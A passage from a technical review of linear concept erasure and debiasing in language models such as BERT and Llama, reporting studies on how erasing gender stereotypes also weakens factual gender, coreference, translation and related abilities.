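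Holstege, Wouters and colleagues found this pattern in an image model (*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, 2023). Their photographs showed waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. They erased the background from the model's representations and trained a new linear classifier to recognise the type of bird. As the share of birds on their usual background rose from 50% to 90%, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background fell from 87.6% to 61.1% with LEACE, but only from 87.3% to 72.4% without erasure. At 90%, accuracy with LEACE was lower on the usual backgrounds (61.1% and 78.6% for the two types of bird) than on the unusual ones (91.1% and 95.4%), as the worked example predicts.

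They also repeated the unused-concept test on text, with a BERT model that detects contradictions. The concept was a pair of exclamation marks added to the second sentence. INLP, R-LACE and LEACE all lowered accuracy, and lowered it more as the correlation rose. The study did not include mean projection, but mean projection has the same kernel as LEACE here, so a classifier newly trained on its output should lose the same information.

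Unlike INLP, both methods stop after one direction for a two-valued concept, so they cannot strip a large representation bare.

### Balancing the fitting data

The simplest remedy is to fit the eraser on examples in which the two labels are independent. In the worked example, the class averages become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and erasure leaves the task coordinate unchanged. Results were similar in the bird experiment, where worst-case accuracy with balanced data after INLP, R-LACE or LEACE was within 0.3 points of accuracy without erasure. However, balancing also changed the data used to train the image model, so the way the eraser was fitted may not fully explain this result.

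Balancing needs labels for both the useful concept and the unwanted one, and it protects only labeled concepts. Balancing by discarding examples can also waste data. If the two labels agree in 90% of examples, only a fifth of the data remains.

Balancing the data also weakens the guarantee, which then holds only for the balanced data. On ordinary text where the labels agree 90% of the time, a new classifier can guess the concept with 90% accuracy from the task feature alone. That is unacceptable if the aim is to hide an author's gender, but it may be fine if the aim is to stop a model from using gender when it could use profession instead.

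Balanced data also helps measure damage. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) edited BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Their control concept was the number of another noun nearer the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". To judge each edit, they used classifiers trained on data in which the two numbers were independent, because otherwise a classifier for one could partly rely on the other. Every method had a tradeoff between editing the subject's number thoroughly and leaving the control undamaged. The erasure methods INLP and R-LACE were far less reliable than edits that switch the subject's number to the opposite value. Canby and colleagues therefore accept the criticism of erasure but do not think it counts against causal probing in general.

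Holstege and colleagues propose another remedy, which fits a task classifier and a concept classifier together and forces their directions to be at right angles. It removes only directions that predict the concept better than they predict the task. On the bird photographs at 90%, this raised worst-case accuracy to 87.8%, compared with 61.1% for LEACE. The method gives up linear guardedness, because the task features it keeps still predict the concept. When they fine-tuned BERT on correlated text, the method did about as well as LEACE. They suspect that fine-tuning had made the two concepts overlap inside the model, and balancing the eraser's data afterwards would not separate them.

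## What models lose when gender is erased: factual gender, coreference and translation

Erasing stereotypical gender should also remove some factual gender, because their directions overlap and the two are correlated in the data. Researchers have measured this loss in frozen Llama and BERT models with up to 13 billion parameters. Both kinds of gender influence the same pronouns, so a test has to separate them.

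### Pronouns after a profession

In their 2025 paper, Holstege and colleagues did this with a regression. They tested 101 profession words that they had not used to fit the erasers. Each word has a stereotype score and a factual score, and both run from −1 (female) to 1 (male). The regression relates these scores to the odds that a model continues with "he" rather than "she":

log(P(he)/P(she)) = b₀ + b₁ × stereotype + b₂ × fact.

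The factual multiplier, e^b₂, is the factor by which the odds of "he" change when a word's factual score rises by 1 and its stereotype score stays the same. A multiplier of 1 means that factual gender has no effect. The two scores were uncorrelated in the test set, which makes their effects easier to tell apart.

| Model | No erasure | SAL | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 |
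| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 |

Both erasers weakened factual gender without eliminating it. Whether that changes which pronoun is more likely depends on the model's initial odds of "he" versus "she". Suppose Llama 3 8B gives odds of 4 to 1 for "he" after a word with no gender of either kind. For a word that is female by definition, the odds would be almost 5 to 1 for "she" in the unedited model, about 2 to 1 for "she" after LEACE, and slightly in favour of "he" after SAL.

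The difference between SAL and LEACE comes from their ranges, as in the four-point example. Suppose the first number in that example is factual gender and the second is the sum of factual and stereotypical gender. A frozen layer that uses only the second number can no longer distinguish "king" from "queen" after SAL, but it still can after LEACE, because LEACE uses the first number to subtract only the stereotype from the second.

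LEACE can do this only if the representation has a separate copy of factual gender. Otherwise, it has to delete the second number, as SAL does. LEACE also removes factual gender that is correlated with the stereotype in the fitting data. Either condition could explain why Llama 3 8B still lost more than half of its multiplier under LEACE.

When LEACE erased gender at several layers, it left factual multipliers of 14.30, 14.35 and 26.12. The factual effect barely fell in some cases and rose in another, so the losses did not simply add up across layers. SAL's multipliers stayed low. The effect can rise because later layers can amplify whatever gender signal remains. The multiplier therefore measures how strongly factual gender affects the pronoun, which is not quite the same as how much factual gender information the representation retains.

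### Erasure built into the weights

Limisiewicz and colleagues found a similar loss after editing a model's weights. Their baseline, an earlier method called DAMA (Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation), changes feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. DAMA inserts 219 professions without factual gender into 11 templates such as "The plumber laughed because". It records the input to a feed-forward layer and searches for the output that would make a gendered pronoun most probable. It then finds directions that link these inputs to the gendered outputs and multiplies the layer's weights by a projection that removes those directions.

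The original DAMA needs a preset number of directions, 256 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 512 for the 13-billion-parameter one. DAMA with LEACE uses LEACE's projection instead, so the data determine the number. The researchers edited nine layers in the two smaller models and twelve in the larger one.

Their regression uses the same two word scores but predicts the difference P(he) − P(she) instead of the odds. The coefficients in the table measure how much that difference changes when a score rises by 1.

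| Model | Score | Unedited | DAMA | DAMA with LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 0.234 | 0.144 | 0.118 |
| | Fact | 0.311 | 0.205 | 0.171 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 0.244 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| | Fact | 0.322 | 0.160 | 0.159 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 0.262 | 0.069 | 0.084 |
| | Fact | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.157 |

These edits were not very selective. In Llama 2 7B, DAMA removed 38% of the stereotype effect and 34% of the factual effect, and adding LEACE raised the losses to 50% and 45%. None of the professions used to fit the edits had factual gender, but the factual effect still fell almost as much as the stereotype effect. The gap was largest in Llama 3 8B, where DAMA with LEACE removed 68% of the stereotype effect and 53% of the factual effect, compared with 74% and 73% for DAMA alone. 2DAMA, a variant designed to protect factual gender, kept more of the factual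 effect than DAMA with LEACE in all three models, but also more of the stereotype effect.

Plain DAMA also made Llama 3 8B lean further towards "he" in general, raising the regression's constant term from 0.082 to 0.144. For a word that is female by definition and has no stereotype, the regression predicted a 25-percentage-point lead for "she" before the edit and a 5-point lead for "he" after it.

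The difference between two pronouns' probabilities can shrink even if their odds stay the same. If "he" falls from 50% to 25% and "she" from 10% to 5%, the difference halves but the odds remain 5 to 1. Some of the loss from DAMA may therefore reflect a lower probability for both pronouns. Holstege and colleagues' regression uses odds, which don't change when both probabilities fall by the same proportion, so their result is better evidence that erasure weakens the distinction between the pronouns.

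General ability changed much less than factual gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. In Llama 2 7B it rose from 21.28 to 21.51 with DAMA and to 23.81 with DAMA and LEACE. In the 13B model it fell from 19.68 to 18.94 with DAMA and was almost unchanged with LEACE. They also tested the models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an easy and a hard part, though the paper's column headings for the two parts appear to be swapped. Llama 2 7B's accuracy on what should be the easy part was 70.2% before editing, 69.8% with DAMA and 68.3% with DAMA and LEACE. On the hard part it was 42.5%, 42.8% and 41.2%. The largest fall was in Llama 3 8B, from 67.1% to 63.0% on the easy part with LEACE, and the researchers suspect that they edited too many of its layers. Judged only by perplexity and ARC,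 these edits would seem nearly harmless, although they removed between a third and three quarters of the effect of factual gender on pronouns.

### Gendered nouns in BERT and ELECTRA

In an earlier experiment, *Don't Forget About Pronouns* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2022) compared gendered and neutral nouns directly, using two sizes of BERT and a small related model, ELECTRA. The researchers trained a probe that rotates a layer's representations into new coordinates and identifies those associated with stereotypical gender, which numbered between 18 and 80 depending on the model. They then set these coordinates to fixed values and rotated the representation back.

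To measure a noun's influence, they masked a pronoun in a short sentence and compared the model's log odds of a male versus a female pronoun when the noun was visible and when it was also masked. They averaged the squared change over 104 gender-neutral nouns, for which it should be close to zero, and over 26 gendered nouns, for which it should be large.

| Model | Layers edited | Neutral nouns | Gendered nouns |
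|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0 | 0.504 | 6.177 |
| | 1 | 0.136 | 2.914 |
| | 2 | 0.102 | 2.213 |
| ELECTRA | 0 | 0.367 | 1.360 |
| | 1 | 0.124 | 0.100 |
| | 2 | 0.073 | 0.048 |
| BERT-large | 0 | 0.099 | 1.363 |
| | 1 | 0.051 | 0.701 |
| | 2 | 0.015 | 0.267 |
| | 4 | 0.033 | 0.061 |

In BERT-base, a gendered noun still had far more influence than a neutral one after editing. In ELECTRA, editing one layer made gendered nouns slightly less influential than neutral ones, so the edit removed more of the useful signal than of the bias. In BERT-large, editing four layers instead of two removed most of the remaining factual signal, while the influence of neutral nouns more than doubled.

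The edits also affected words that had nothing to do with gender. On ordinary English sentences, editing one layer lowered BERT-base's accuracy at filling in masked words from 52.6% to 47.9%, and ELECTRA's from 49.9% to 42.9%. BERT-large lost only 0.1 percentage points when one layer was edited, but 3.7 when four were.

### Sentences that state a person's gender

Profession lists and short templates leave out most of the ways text reveals gender. Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DiFair*, built a broader test from 2,506 sentences, each with one masked word. Most of the sentences come from Wikipedia and the rest from Reddit. In 984, another part of the sentence determines the gender, as in "The lady made [MASK] Spurs debut in the North London derby." The other 1,522 have no such clue.

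For each sentence, the test computes the absolute difference between the probabilities of the most likely masculine word and the most likely feminine word. The gender-specific score is the average difference over sentences with a clue. The gender-neutral score is one minus the average difference over sentences without one. An ideal model would score 100% on both, while a model that always gave the two words equal probability would score 100% on the gender-neutral score and 0% on the gender-specific score.

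Zakizadeh and colleagues tested five debiasing methods:

- Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) trains the model further on text with the gendered words swapped.
- ADELE uses the same kind of text but trains only small modules added to the model.
- Dropout trains the model further while randomly switching off more of its units than usual.
- Auto-Debias finds prompts on which the model's predictions differ most by gender and trains the model to make them equal.
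- Orthogonal projection aims to remove gender bias from the representations while keeping the rest of their meaning.

The table gives their scores in percent.

| Method | BERT-base, specific | BERT-base, neutral | RoBERTa-base, specific | RoBERTa-base, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 63.9 | 58.0 | 73.4 |
| CDA | 34.1 | 86.4 | 32.8 | 82.6 |
| ADELE | 34.3 | 80.2 | 42.2 | 70.7 |
| Dropout | 55.2 | 68.6 | 57.3 | 78.9 |
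| Auto-Debias | 13.9 | 91.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Orthogonal projection | 59.5 | 60.5 | 53.5 | 80.3 |

The largest losses came from methods that retrain the model, so linear erasure is not the only cause of this damage. Dropout did little harm here but cut BERT-large's gender-specific score from 64.8% to 19.7%. Auto-Debias is the clearest example of damage that general tests can miss. Its developers had found no harm on GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks, but it removed about three quarters of BERT-base's gender-specific score.

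Orthogonal projection appears to do much less damage, but we can infer little about SAL or LEACE from this result. Despite its name, the method changes the training objective, so the model can adapt in a way that a frozen model cannot. It also made BERT-base slightly less neutral, so the result for that model doesn't show that factual gender information can survive debiasing.

The gender-specific score uses the absolute difference, so a model that confidently chose the wrong gender would score as well as one that confidently chose the right one. A fall in the score means that the model has become less decisive where the text states a gender, but the score doesn't show whether the model's choices are correct.

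A less decisive model may also just be worse at predicting words. Zakizadeh and colleagues measured how often a model's top prediction for the masked word was any gendered word, right or wrong. The share was 80% for BERT-base but 58% for DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, so DistilBERT's high neutrality score of 93% came partly from its general weakness. The researchers attribute the losses from debiasing mainly to low confidence in the gendered words. That fits most of their results, but after ADELE the share for RoBERTa-base fell from 80% to 16%, which means the model had largely stopped predicting gendered words.

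Tests that contain only stereotypes miss these losses and can even count them as improvements, because a model that can no longer distinguish gender at all will look unbiased. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) also found this after switching off individual neurons.

### Coreference

Erasing gender may improve a model's performance on one common test of coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. The test, WinoBias, contains sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she was caring." In context, the pronoun refers to the nurse whether it is "she" or "he". A model that relies on stereotypes will do better with "she" than with "he". The gap between its accuracy on sentences that match stereotypes and on those that don't measures its bias.

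In the experiments of Limisiewicz and colleagues, this gap shrank in every model. In Llama 2 7B, it fell from 33.6 points to 27.3 with DAMA and 22.9 with DAMA and LEACE. The corresponding figures were 35.0, 26.4 and 26.5 in Llama 2 13B, and 36.8, 20.3 and 18.8 in Llama 3 8B. The gap between masculine and feminine cases changed less consistently. With LEACE, it narrowed from 7.3 to 5.4 points in Llama 2 7B, widened from 0.3 to 2.4 in Llama 2 13B and did not change in Llama 3 8B.

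Overall coreference accuracy can rise or fall when the gap shrinks. Suppose a model gets 80% of the stereotypical sentences right and 46% of the others, for an average of 63%. An edit could cut the gap from 34 points to 23 by raising the lower figure to 57%, which brings the average up to 68.5%, or by reducing the higher figure to 69%, which brings it down to 57.5%. Limisiewicz and colleagues report only the gaps, so their results fit either case. Holstege and colleagues suggest that overall accuracy can rise after erasure, but they graph their WinoBias results without giving the accuracies as numbers.

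A rise is plausible, because gender is misleading in half of these sentences and unnecessary in the rest. Older work that used retraining also found a rise. In *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa further on text with balanced pronouns. Accuracy on Winogender, a similar coreference test, rose from 50.9% to 57.3%, but the average GLUE score fell from 86.5 to 80.2. When they trained only new embeddings for profession words, Winogender accuracy was 64.5% and the average GLUE score was 83.3.

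The one measured drop comes from a different task. Limisiewicz and Mareček tested whether models could restore a masked pronoun in GAP, a set of 8,908 paragraphs about people who are usually mentioned by name. Removing the stereotype coordinates lowered accuracy more on these pronouns than on ordinary masked words. Keeping the coordinates that carried factual gender made the drop smaller, and in BERT-large and ELECTRA it could raise accuracy above its original level.

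These results are compatible because the two tasks depend on gender differently. In WinoBias, the model has to identify the person a pronoun refers to, and the meaning of the sentence is enough to do that. In GAP, the model is given the person and has to predict the pronoun, so it needs the person's gender. The evidence therefore suggests that erasure does little harm, and perhaps some good, when a model can resolve a pronoun from meaning alone, but does harm when the model has to produce a pronoun that matches someone's gender. Neither test covers sentences such as "The king greeted the queen because she had returned", where factual gender helps to identify the person. Erasure is more likely to hurt coreference in these sentences than in WinoBias.

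### Translation

Translating English into German or Czech often requires choosing a gender that the English sentence leaves implicit. German marks gender on articles such as "der" and "die", and Czech marks it on past-tense verbs. Limisiewicz and colleagues tested this with ALMA-R, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 trained to translate. They fitted DAMA with LEACE on prompts in which the next German or Czech word reveals the gender of a profession, then edited 11 layers.

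They measured the quality of ordinary translations with chrF, which compares short sequences of characters with those in a human translation, and COMET, which uses a model trained to judge translations. For gender they used WinoMT, which resembles WinoBias but scores whether the translated profession has the right grammatical gender, and BUG, which does the same for naturally occurring sentences. The gaps in the table are differences in F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly assigned genders.

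| Measure | German, before | German, after | Czech, before | Czech, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF, from English | 58.1 | 55.4 | 53.8 | 50.1 |
| COMET, from English | 86.7 | 85.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 |
| chrF, into English | 57.0 | 56.7 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| COMET, into English | 85.0 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 86.9 |
| Stereotype gap, WinoMT | 30.5 | 20.5 | 26.3 | 21.6 |
| Masculine–feminine gap, WinoMT | 3.7 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 17.7 |
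| Stereotype gap, BUG | 7.8 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| Masculine–feminine gap, BUG | 32.5 | 33.6 | 9.2 | 18.0 |

The edit reduced reliance on stereotypes in both German and Czech. On WinoMT, however, it increased the advantage of masculine over feminine forms by 6.3 points in German and 15.6 in Czech. On BUG, this gap nearly doubled in Czech but hardly changed in German.

A likely explanation is that the edit weakened the clues that identify a person as a woman. The model has to choose a grammatical form, and if it defaults to the masculine when the clues are weak, most of the new errors will affect women. The pattern resembles Llama 3 8B's stronger lean towards "he" after DAMA. The gaps alone cannot confirm this explanation, because they would also widen if masculine forms improved and feminine ones stayed the same. 2DAMA, with a setting that protects more factual gender, reduced the Czech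 gap on WinoMT to 7.2 points.

Almost all of the loss in overall quality occurred in translation out of English. Damage to grammatical gender would produce this pattern, because English nouns and articles do not mark it. German and Czech give a gender to every noun, including those for objects, so an edit that disturbs the choice between "der" and "die" could cause errors even in sentences that mention no people. But the researchers also fitted the edit while the model was producing German and Czech, so it may have damaged those languages more generally. An edit that removed the same number of random directions would help separate these explanations.

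### Facts about people

To choose "she" after "waitress", a model must know what the word means. It might store and retrieve facts about people quite differently, such as the fact that Marie Skłodowska-Curie was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. Limisiewicz and colleagues do not test whether their edited models can still recall such facts.

No study appears to have directly tested whether linear erasure of gender damages this kind of recall. GAP comes closest because its paragraphs are about named people, but a first name or another pronoun often reveals the answer. DiFair replaces most names and dates with random ones to stop models from relying on memory. However, some of its 220 sentences of one type keep their historical context, such as one about the baptism of a future US president, "Maarten Van Buren". On this type, orthogonal projection left BERT-base's score almost unchanged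 (64.1% before and 64.6% after) and lowered RoBERTa-base's from 59.7% to 51.6%. The same type also includes sentences with plain clues such as "mom", so the drop could come from either kind of knowledge. The small changes in ARC accuracy do not settle the question either, because science questions seldom depend on anyone's gender.

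## Tracing the loss to shared dimensions, neurons and circuits

Overlapping directions would explain why erasing gender stereotypes weakens factual gender information. But an edit can also damage a model in general, so the behavioural losses alone do not prove that stereotypes and factual gender share any of the model's internal components. Researchers have therefore looked for overlap in layers, neurons and connections, and one group trained models that differ in how much two bodies of knowledge overlap.

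### Overlap in twelve layers of Llama 2 13B

Limisiewicz and colleagues measured the overlap between stereotypical and factual gender in twelve feed-forward layers of Llama 2 13B while editing them with 2DAMA, the variant of their method designed to protect factual gender. For each layer, they estimated how strongly its output covaries with stereotypical gender, using prompts about 219 professions. They did the same for factual gender, using 13 pairs of nouns such as "king" and "queen" in the same templates. 2DAMA erases the dimensions that carry stereotypical gender, except for a few in which that signal is very weak relative to the factual one.

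| Layer | Factual covariance erased | Stereotype covariance erased | Dimensions erased | Dimensions spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 69.4% | 99.6% | 712 | 12 |
| 27 | 64.0% | 99.4% | 774 | 18 |
| 28 | 62.4% | 99.0% | 782 | 22 |
| 29 | 65.4% | 99.5% | 750 | 17 |
| 30 | 64.0% | 99.5% | 713 | 19 |
| 31 | 57.6% | 99.3% | 304 | 12 |
| 32 | 57.0% | 99.2% | 387 | 16 |
| 33 | 60.1% | 99.2% | 469 | 17 |
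| 34 | 61.3% | 99.2% | 716 | 21 |
| 35 | 62.2% | 99.2% | 621 | 18 |
| 36 | 54.0% | 98.9% | 406 | 20 |
| 37 | 57.2% | 99.1% | 409 | 18 |

Every layer lost more than half of its factual covariance, even though the method was designed to preserve it. Chance overlap cannot explain this, because the edit erased only 6% to 15% of each layer's 5,120 output dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would remove roughly the same share of the factual signal. The size of the erased subspace made little difference. Layers that lost more than 600 dimensions lost 61% to 69% of their factual covariance, and layers that lost fewer than 500 lost 54% to 60%.

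Limisiewicz and colleagues also found that a few dimensions with high covariance carry most of the factual signal, while the stereotypical signal is spread thinly over many. A few strong dimensions should be easy to spare, so the loss presumably occurs because some of them also carry too much stereotypical signal to keep. The difference in spread may come partly from the data, because the 26 nouns used for the factual signal can vary in fewer ways than the 219 professions used for the stereotypical signal.

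Correlated labels probably did not cause this overlap, because the professions used to find the stereotypical signal have no factual gender. However, the measurement makes some overlap almost inevitable. It defines both signals by the layer outputs that make a gendered pronoun probable, and a layer can raise the probability of "she" in much the same way after "nurse" as after "queen". The table is therefore good evidence that the two signals overlap where the model prepares its choice of pronoun, but weaker evidence that the model stores the meanings of "nurse" and "queen" along the same directions.

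These percentages also don't predict how much the model's behaviour will change. The same edit removed 99% of the stereotype covariance but reduced the effect of stereotypes on pronouns by only 51%, probably because the attention layers and the unedited feed-forward layers still carried gender information. It reduced the effect of factual gender by 36%.

### What a single erased direction contains

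Covariance with one other signal says nothing about the rest of what an erased subspace holds. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, measured this more generally by asking how much the subspace tells the model about its next word. They split each last-layer representation into the part that an orthogonal projection erases and the part that remains. They then used mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. All the quantities below assume that the value of the concept is already known, so they count only other information:

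containment = 1 − I(next word; erased part) / I(next word; whole representation)

stability = I(next word; remaining part) / I(next word; whole representation)

A containment of 1 means the erased part holds only the concept, and a stability of 1 means the remaining part still holds everything else required to predict the next word.

Correlated features complicate such measurements. Guerner and colleagues give the example of a language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The verb then reveals the grammatical number even after a perfect erasure of the number direction, and removing all number information would mean erasing the verb as well. To avoid counting such correlations, they randomly pair the erased part of one text with the remaining part of another, which makes the two parts independent.

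They used LEACE to find one direction for the grammatical number of English verbs ("walks" or "walk") and another for the gender of French adjectives. The erasure ratio in the table is the share of the model's information about a concept that is lost when its direction is removed.

| Concept | Model | Erasure | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number | GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
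| Verb number | Llama 2 7B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Grammatical gender | French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

In Llama 2 7B, the single direction encoding number carried 22% as much other information about the next word as the whole representation. Yet stability was slightly above 1, so removing the direction caused no measurable loss. Both results can be true if the remaining dimensions hold copies of the same information. An erased subspace can therefore contain much unrelated information without the model losing it.

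Erasing French gender seems to do even less collateral damage, but the eraser removed only 57% of the gender information, and weak erasure would be expected to do little damage. Guerner and colleagues attribute the weak erasure to the French model, which is smaller than GPT-2 large and had less training data. Sentiment in restaurant reviews, split into topics such as food and noise, was harder to isolate, with stability as low as 0.60. Averaged over all concepts and models, containment was 0.77 and stability was 0.83. The researchers take the containment figure as a sign that the concepts are highly correlated with other features.

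They also tested whether the models use these directions. They replaced each text's component along the number direction with components from texts that required a chosen number, singular or plural. Both English models then preferred the verb form for that number almost as often as they had preferred the correct form before the edit, which is causal evidence that the direction controls verb number. The same intervention failed for French gender.

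These results apply to the last layer, where only the conversion to word scores remains. An edit in an earlier layer can do further damage as later layers process the result, and stability at the last layer does not rule this out. Guerner and colleagues also did not compare factual with stereotypical gender.

### Circuits for facts and stereotypes

*GKnow*, a benchmark that Veloso and Schütze published in May 2026, makes that comparison. Each prompt contains a clue to someone's gender, and the model has to continue it with a gendered word. The clue can be a pronoun, a name, an explicit word such as "woman", a noun with factual gender such as "sister", or a stereotype such as "nurse". The expected answer comes from the same five categories. For example, the answer to "The nurse is nice, isn't" is "she", and the answer to "The woman is called" might be "Mary". A prompt counts as stereotypical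 if its clue or its answer relies on a stereotype. The study used 6,992 of the benchmark's 91,490 prompts.

Veloso and Schütze used these prompts to find circuits in Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 7B. A circuit is a small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers that can do a task almost by itself. They paired each prompt with a copy in which the subject has the opposite gender, then used a method called EAP-IG to estimate how much the model's answer would change if a given connection carried the signal from the copy instead. EAP-IG uses gradients, which is much faster than testing more than a million connections one at a time. They kept the highest-scoring connections, adding 10,000 (less than 1% of the total) at a time, until the circuit reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour.

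They then ran each circuit on the other tasks. The table shows the share of Llama's original behaviour that a circuit recovered.

| Task | Task's own circuit | Other circuit tested | Recovered by the other circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun after a factual noun | 0.88 | Pronoun after a stereotype | 0.87 |
| Pronoun after a stereotype | 0.89 | Pronoun after a factual noun | 0.75 |
| Gender word after a factual noun | 0.81 | Gender word after a stereotype | 0.83 |
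| Gender word after a stereotype | 0.80 | Gender word after a factual noun | 0.71 |
| Gender word after a pronoun | 0.91 | Gender word after a stereotype | 1.00 |

In the last row, a circuit found using stereotypes fully recovered performance on a factual task, completing sentences such as "She identifies as". Disabling that circuit to remove the stereotype would probably disable the factual task too.

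The size of the circuits may explain part of this result. The two circuits in the last row share only 8% of their combined connections, but the stereotype circuit could still fully recover the factual task if it is much larger and contains most of the factual circuit. The reverse test is consistent with this explanation, since the factual circuit recovered only 42% of the stereotype task. Testing a circuit as large as the stereotype circuit, but from a task unrelated to gender, would show how much size matters.

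When Llama predicted a pronoun, the factual circuits shared more of their combined connections with one another (57% to 67%) than with the stereotype circuit (40% to 46%). This pattern did not hold when Llama predicted a gender word. There, the circuits for factual nouns and for stereotypes shared 42% of their connections, while the circuits for factual nouns and for pronouns, both factual, shared only 16%. Whether the clue was a noun or a pronoun seems to have mattered more in that case than whether it was a fact.

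Two signals can share a connection without sharing a direction. A connection carries a whole vector, so the signals can lie in orthogonal directions, and a linear eraser could then remove one and keep the other. The circuit results make overlap between directions plausible but do not measure it.

### Switching off neurons

Veloso and Schütze also looked for overlap in individual neurons of the feed-forward layers. To measure how important each neuron was for predicting gender from stereotypes, they raised it from zero to its actual value in 20 steps and added up the effect on the probability of the expected word. They then set the 10 or 50 most important neurons to zero.

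Veloso and Schütze tested the edited models on held-out GKnow prompts and on two older benchmarks, StereoSet and DiFair. StereoSet offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated completion for each sentence. For DiFair, which Zakizadeh and colleagues created, Veloso and Schütze report the gap in probability between masculine and feminine words. They used only the sentences in which the missing word comes last, which left 104 from StereoSet and 112 from DiFair. All results are percentages.

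| Measure | Llama, unedited | 10 off | 50 off | Olmo, unedited | 10 off | 50 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GKnow, expected word, stereotypical prompts | 67.7 | 63.6 | 47.0 | 63.7 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| GKnow, expected word, factual prompts | 91.5 | 90.1 | 79.9 | 90.1 | 85.5 | 82.8 |
| StereoSet, stereotypical completion | 65.3 | 64.1 | 62.6 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 61.4 |
| DiFair gap, neutral sentences | 6.5 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
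| DiFair gap, gendered sentences | 45.6 | 40.3 | 15.3 | 48.3 | 39.2 | 26.7 |

The edit was hardly selective. Turning off 50 neurons shrank Llama's gap by about two thirds both in neutral sentences, where a gap is a sign of bias, and in sentences that state a gender, where the correct prediction depends on it. In Olmo, the gaps shrank by 50% and 45%, respectively. Llama preferred the expected word in every factual GKnow prompt before the edit and in 89.6% of them afterward. It preferred the opposite gender in 5.5% and a neutral word in the rest.

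Bias benchmarks alone would not have revealed this damage. On StereoSet, Olmo's preference for stereotypical completions fell by 4 percentage points, which looks like modest progress. Llama's score showed only a small change that was not statistically significant, so the edit appears to have had almost no effect. GKnow's stereotypical prompts alone would have been even more misleading. On those prompts, Llama's probability for the stereotypical word fell by 21 points and its probability for a neutral word such as "they" rose by 26, which is roughly the goal of debiasing.

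Two control experiments support the view that the same neurons serve facts and stereotypes. Switching off random neurons in Llama changed the GKnow probabilities by at most 0.02 points. Switching off neurons that ranked highly only for stereotypes changed them by at most 0.3 points and changed none of the model's choices. Most of the neurons that mattered for stereotypes therefore also mattered for facts, though neurons that rank highly for only one of the two may simply have weaker effects.

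One neuron in Olmo's layer 29 shows how this sharing can arise. It raises the probability of "her" and "she" and lowers that of "he" and "his", and it ranked highly for both factual nouns and stereotypes. Such a neuron helps predict the pronoun after both "waitress" and "nurse". Switching off neurons like this can also harm grammar. After the researchers switched off just five neurons in Olmo, personal pronouns appeared 130 times among its ten most likely next words across stereotypical pronoun prompts, down from 308, while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344.

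The amount of damage depends heavily on how the neurons are disabled. When Veloso and Schütze set the 50 neurons to their average values instead of zero, Llama's gap in gendered DiFair sentences fell only to 43.2%. In Olmo, however, the probability of the expected word in factual prompts dropped to 57.5%, far below the 82.8% it kept when the neurons were set to zero. Either replacement can put a model in a state that never occurred in training, so the intervention itself may cause some of the loss.

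Ablating neurons also differs from erasing a fitted subspace. Ablation removes everything the chosen neurons contribute, but it does not guarantee linear guardedness, because other neurons and attention heads can still write along the same directions. A fitted concept direction usually combines small contributions from many neurons. The size of the losses in GKnow therefore does not indicate how large the losses from LEACE would be in the same models.

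### Training models with less overlap

All of this evidence comes from models whose overlap the researchers did not control. A test of whether overlap causes damage would vary only the overlap. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, came close to this with six language models of 254 million parameters. They trained all six on the same English Wikipedia text but separated biology from other knowledge to different degrees.

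They did this by reserving one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology. During separated training, biology articles could change only the reserved part. A random tenth of the other articles passed through the model with that part switched off, so the model learned to work without it. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual. They trained the six models this way for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps.

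To check the result, the researchers averaged each article's last-layer representations and compared biology articles with others. Three measures of the distance between the two groups grew as separated training increased, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%. As a control, they compared two groups that the procedure had not tried to separate, where the distance grew only a quarter to a third as much.

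They then tried to make each model forget biology by unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge. They used three methods:

- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) trains the model to predict biology text worse and other text well.
- Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains the model on other text while pushing its weights away from their original values.
- Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the representations of biology text in one layer towards random directions and holds those of other text in place.

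Wybitul and colleagues compared the models after each had forgotten the same amount, measured as a 0.4 rise in prediction loss on biology. With both WGA and RMU, the most separated models lost about four times less on other text than the ordinary model did. With WDR they lost about 1.3 times less, but the error ranges overlapped. The RMU result also needs some caution, because its losses on other text were about a hundred times smaller than those of WDR, and the model with only 20% separated training did about as well as the most separated ones.

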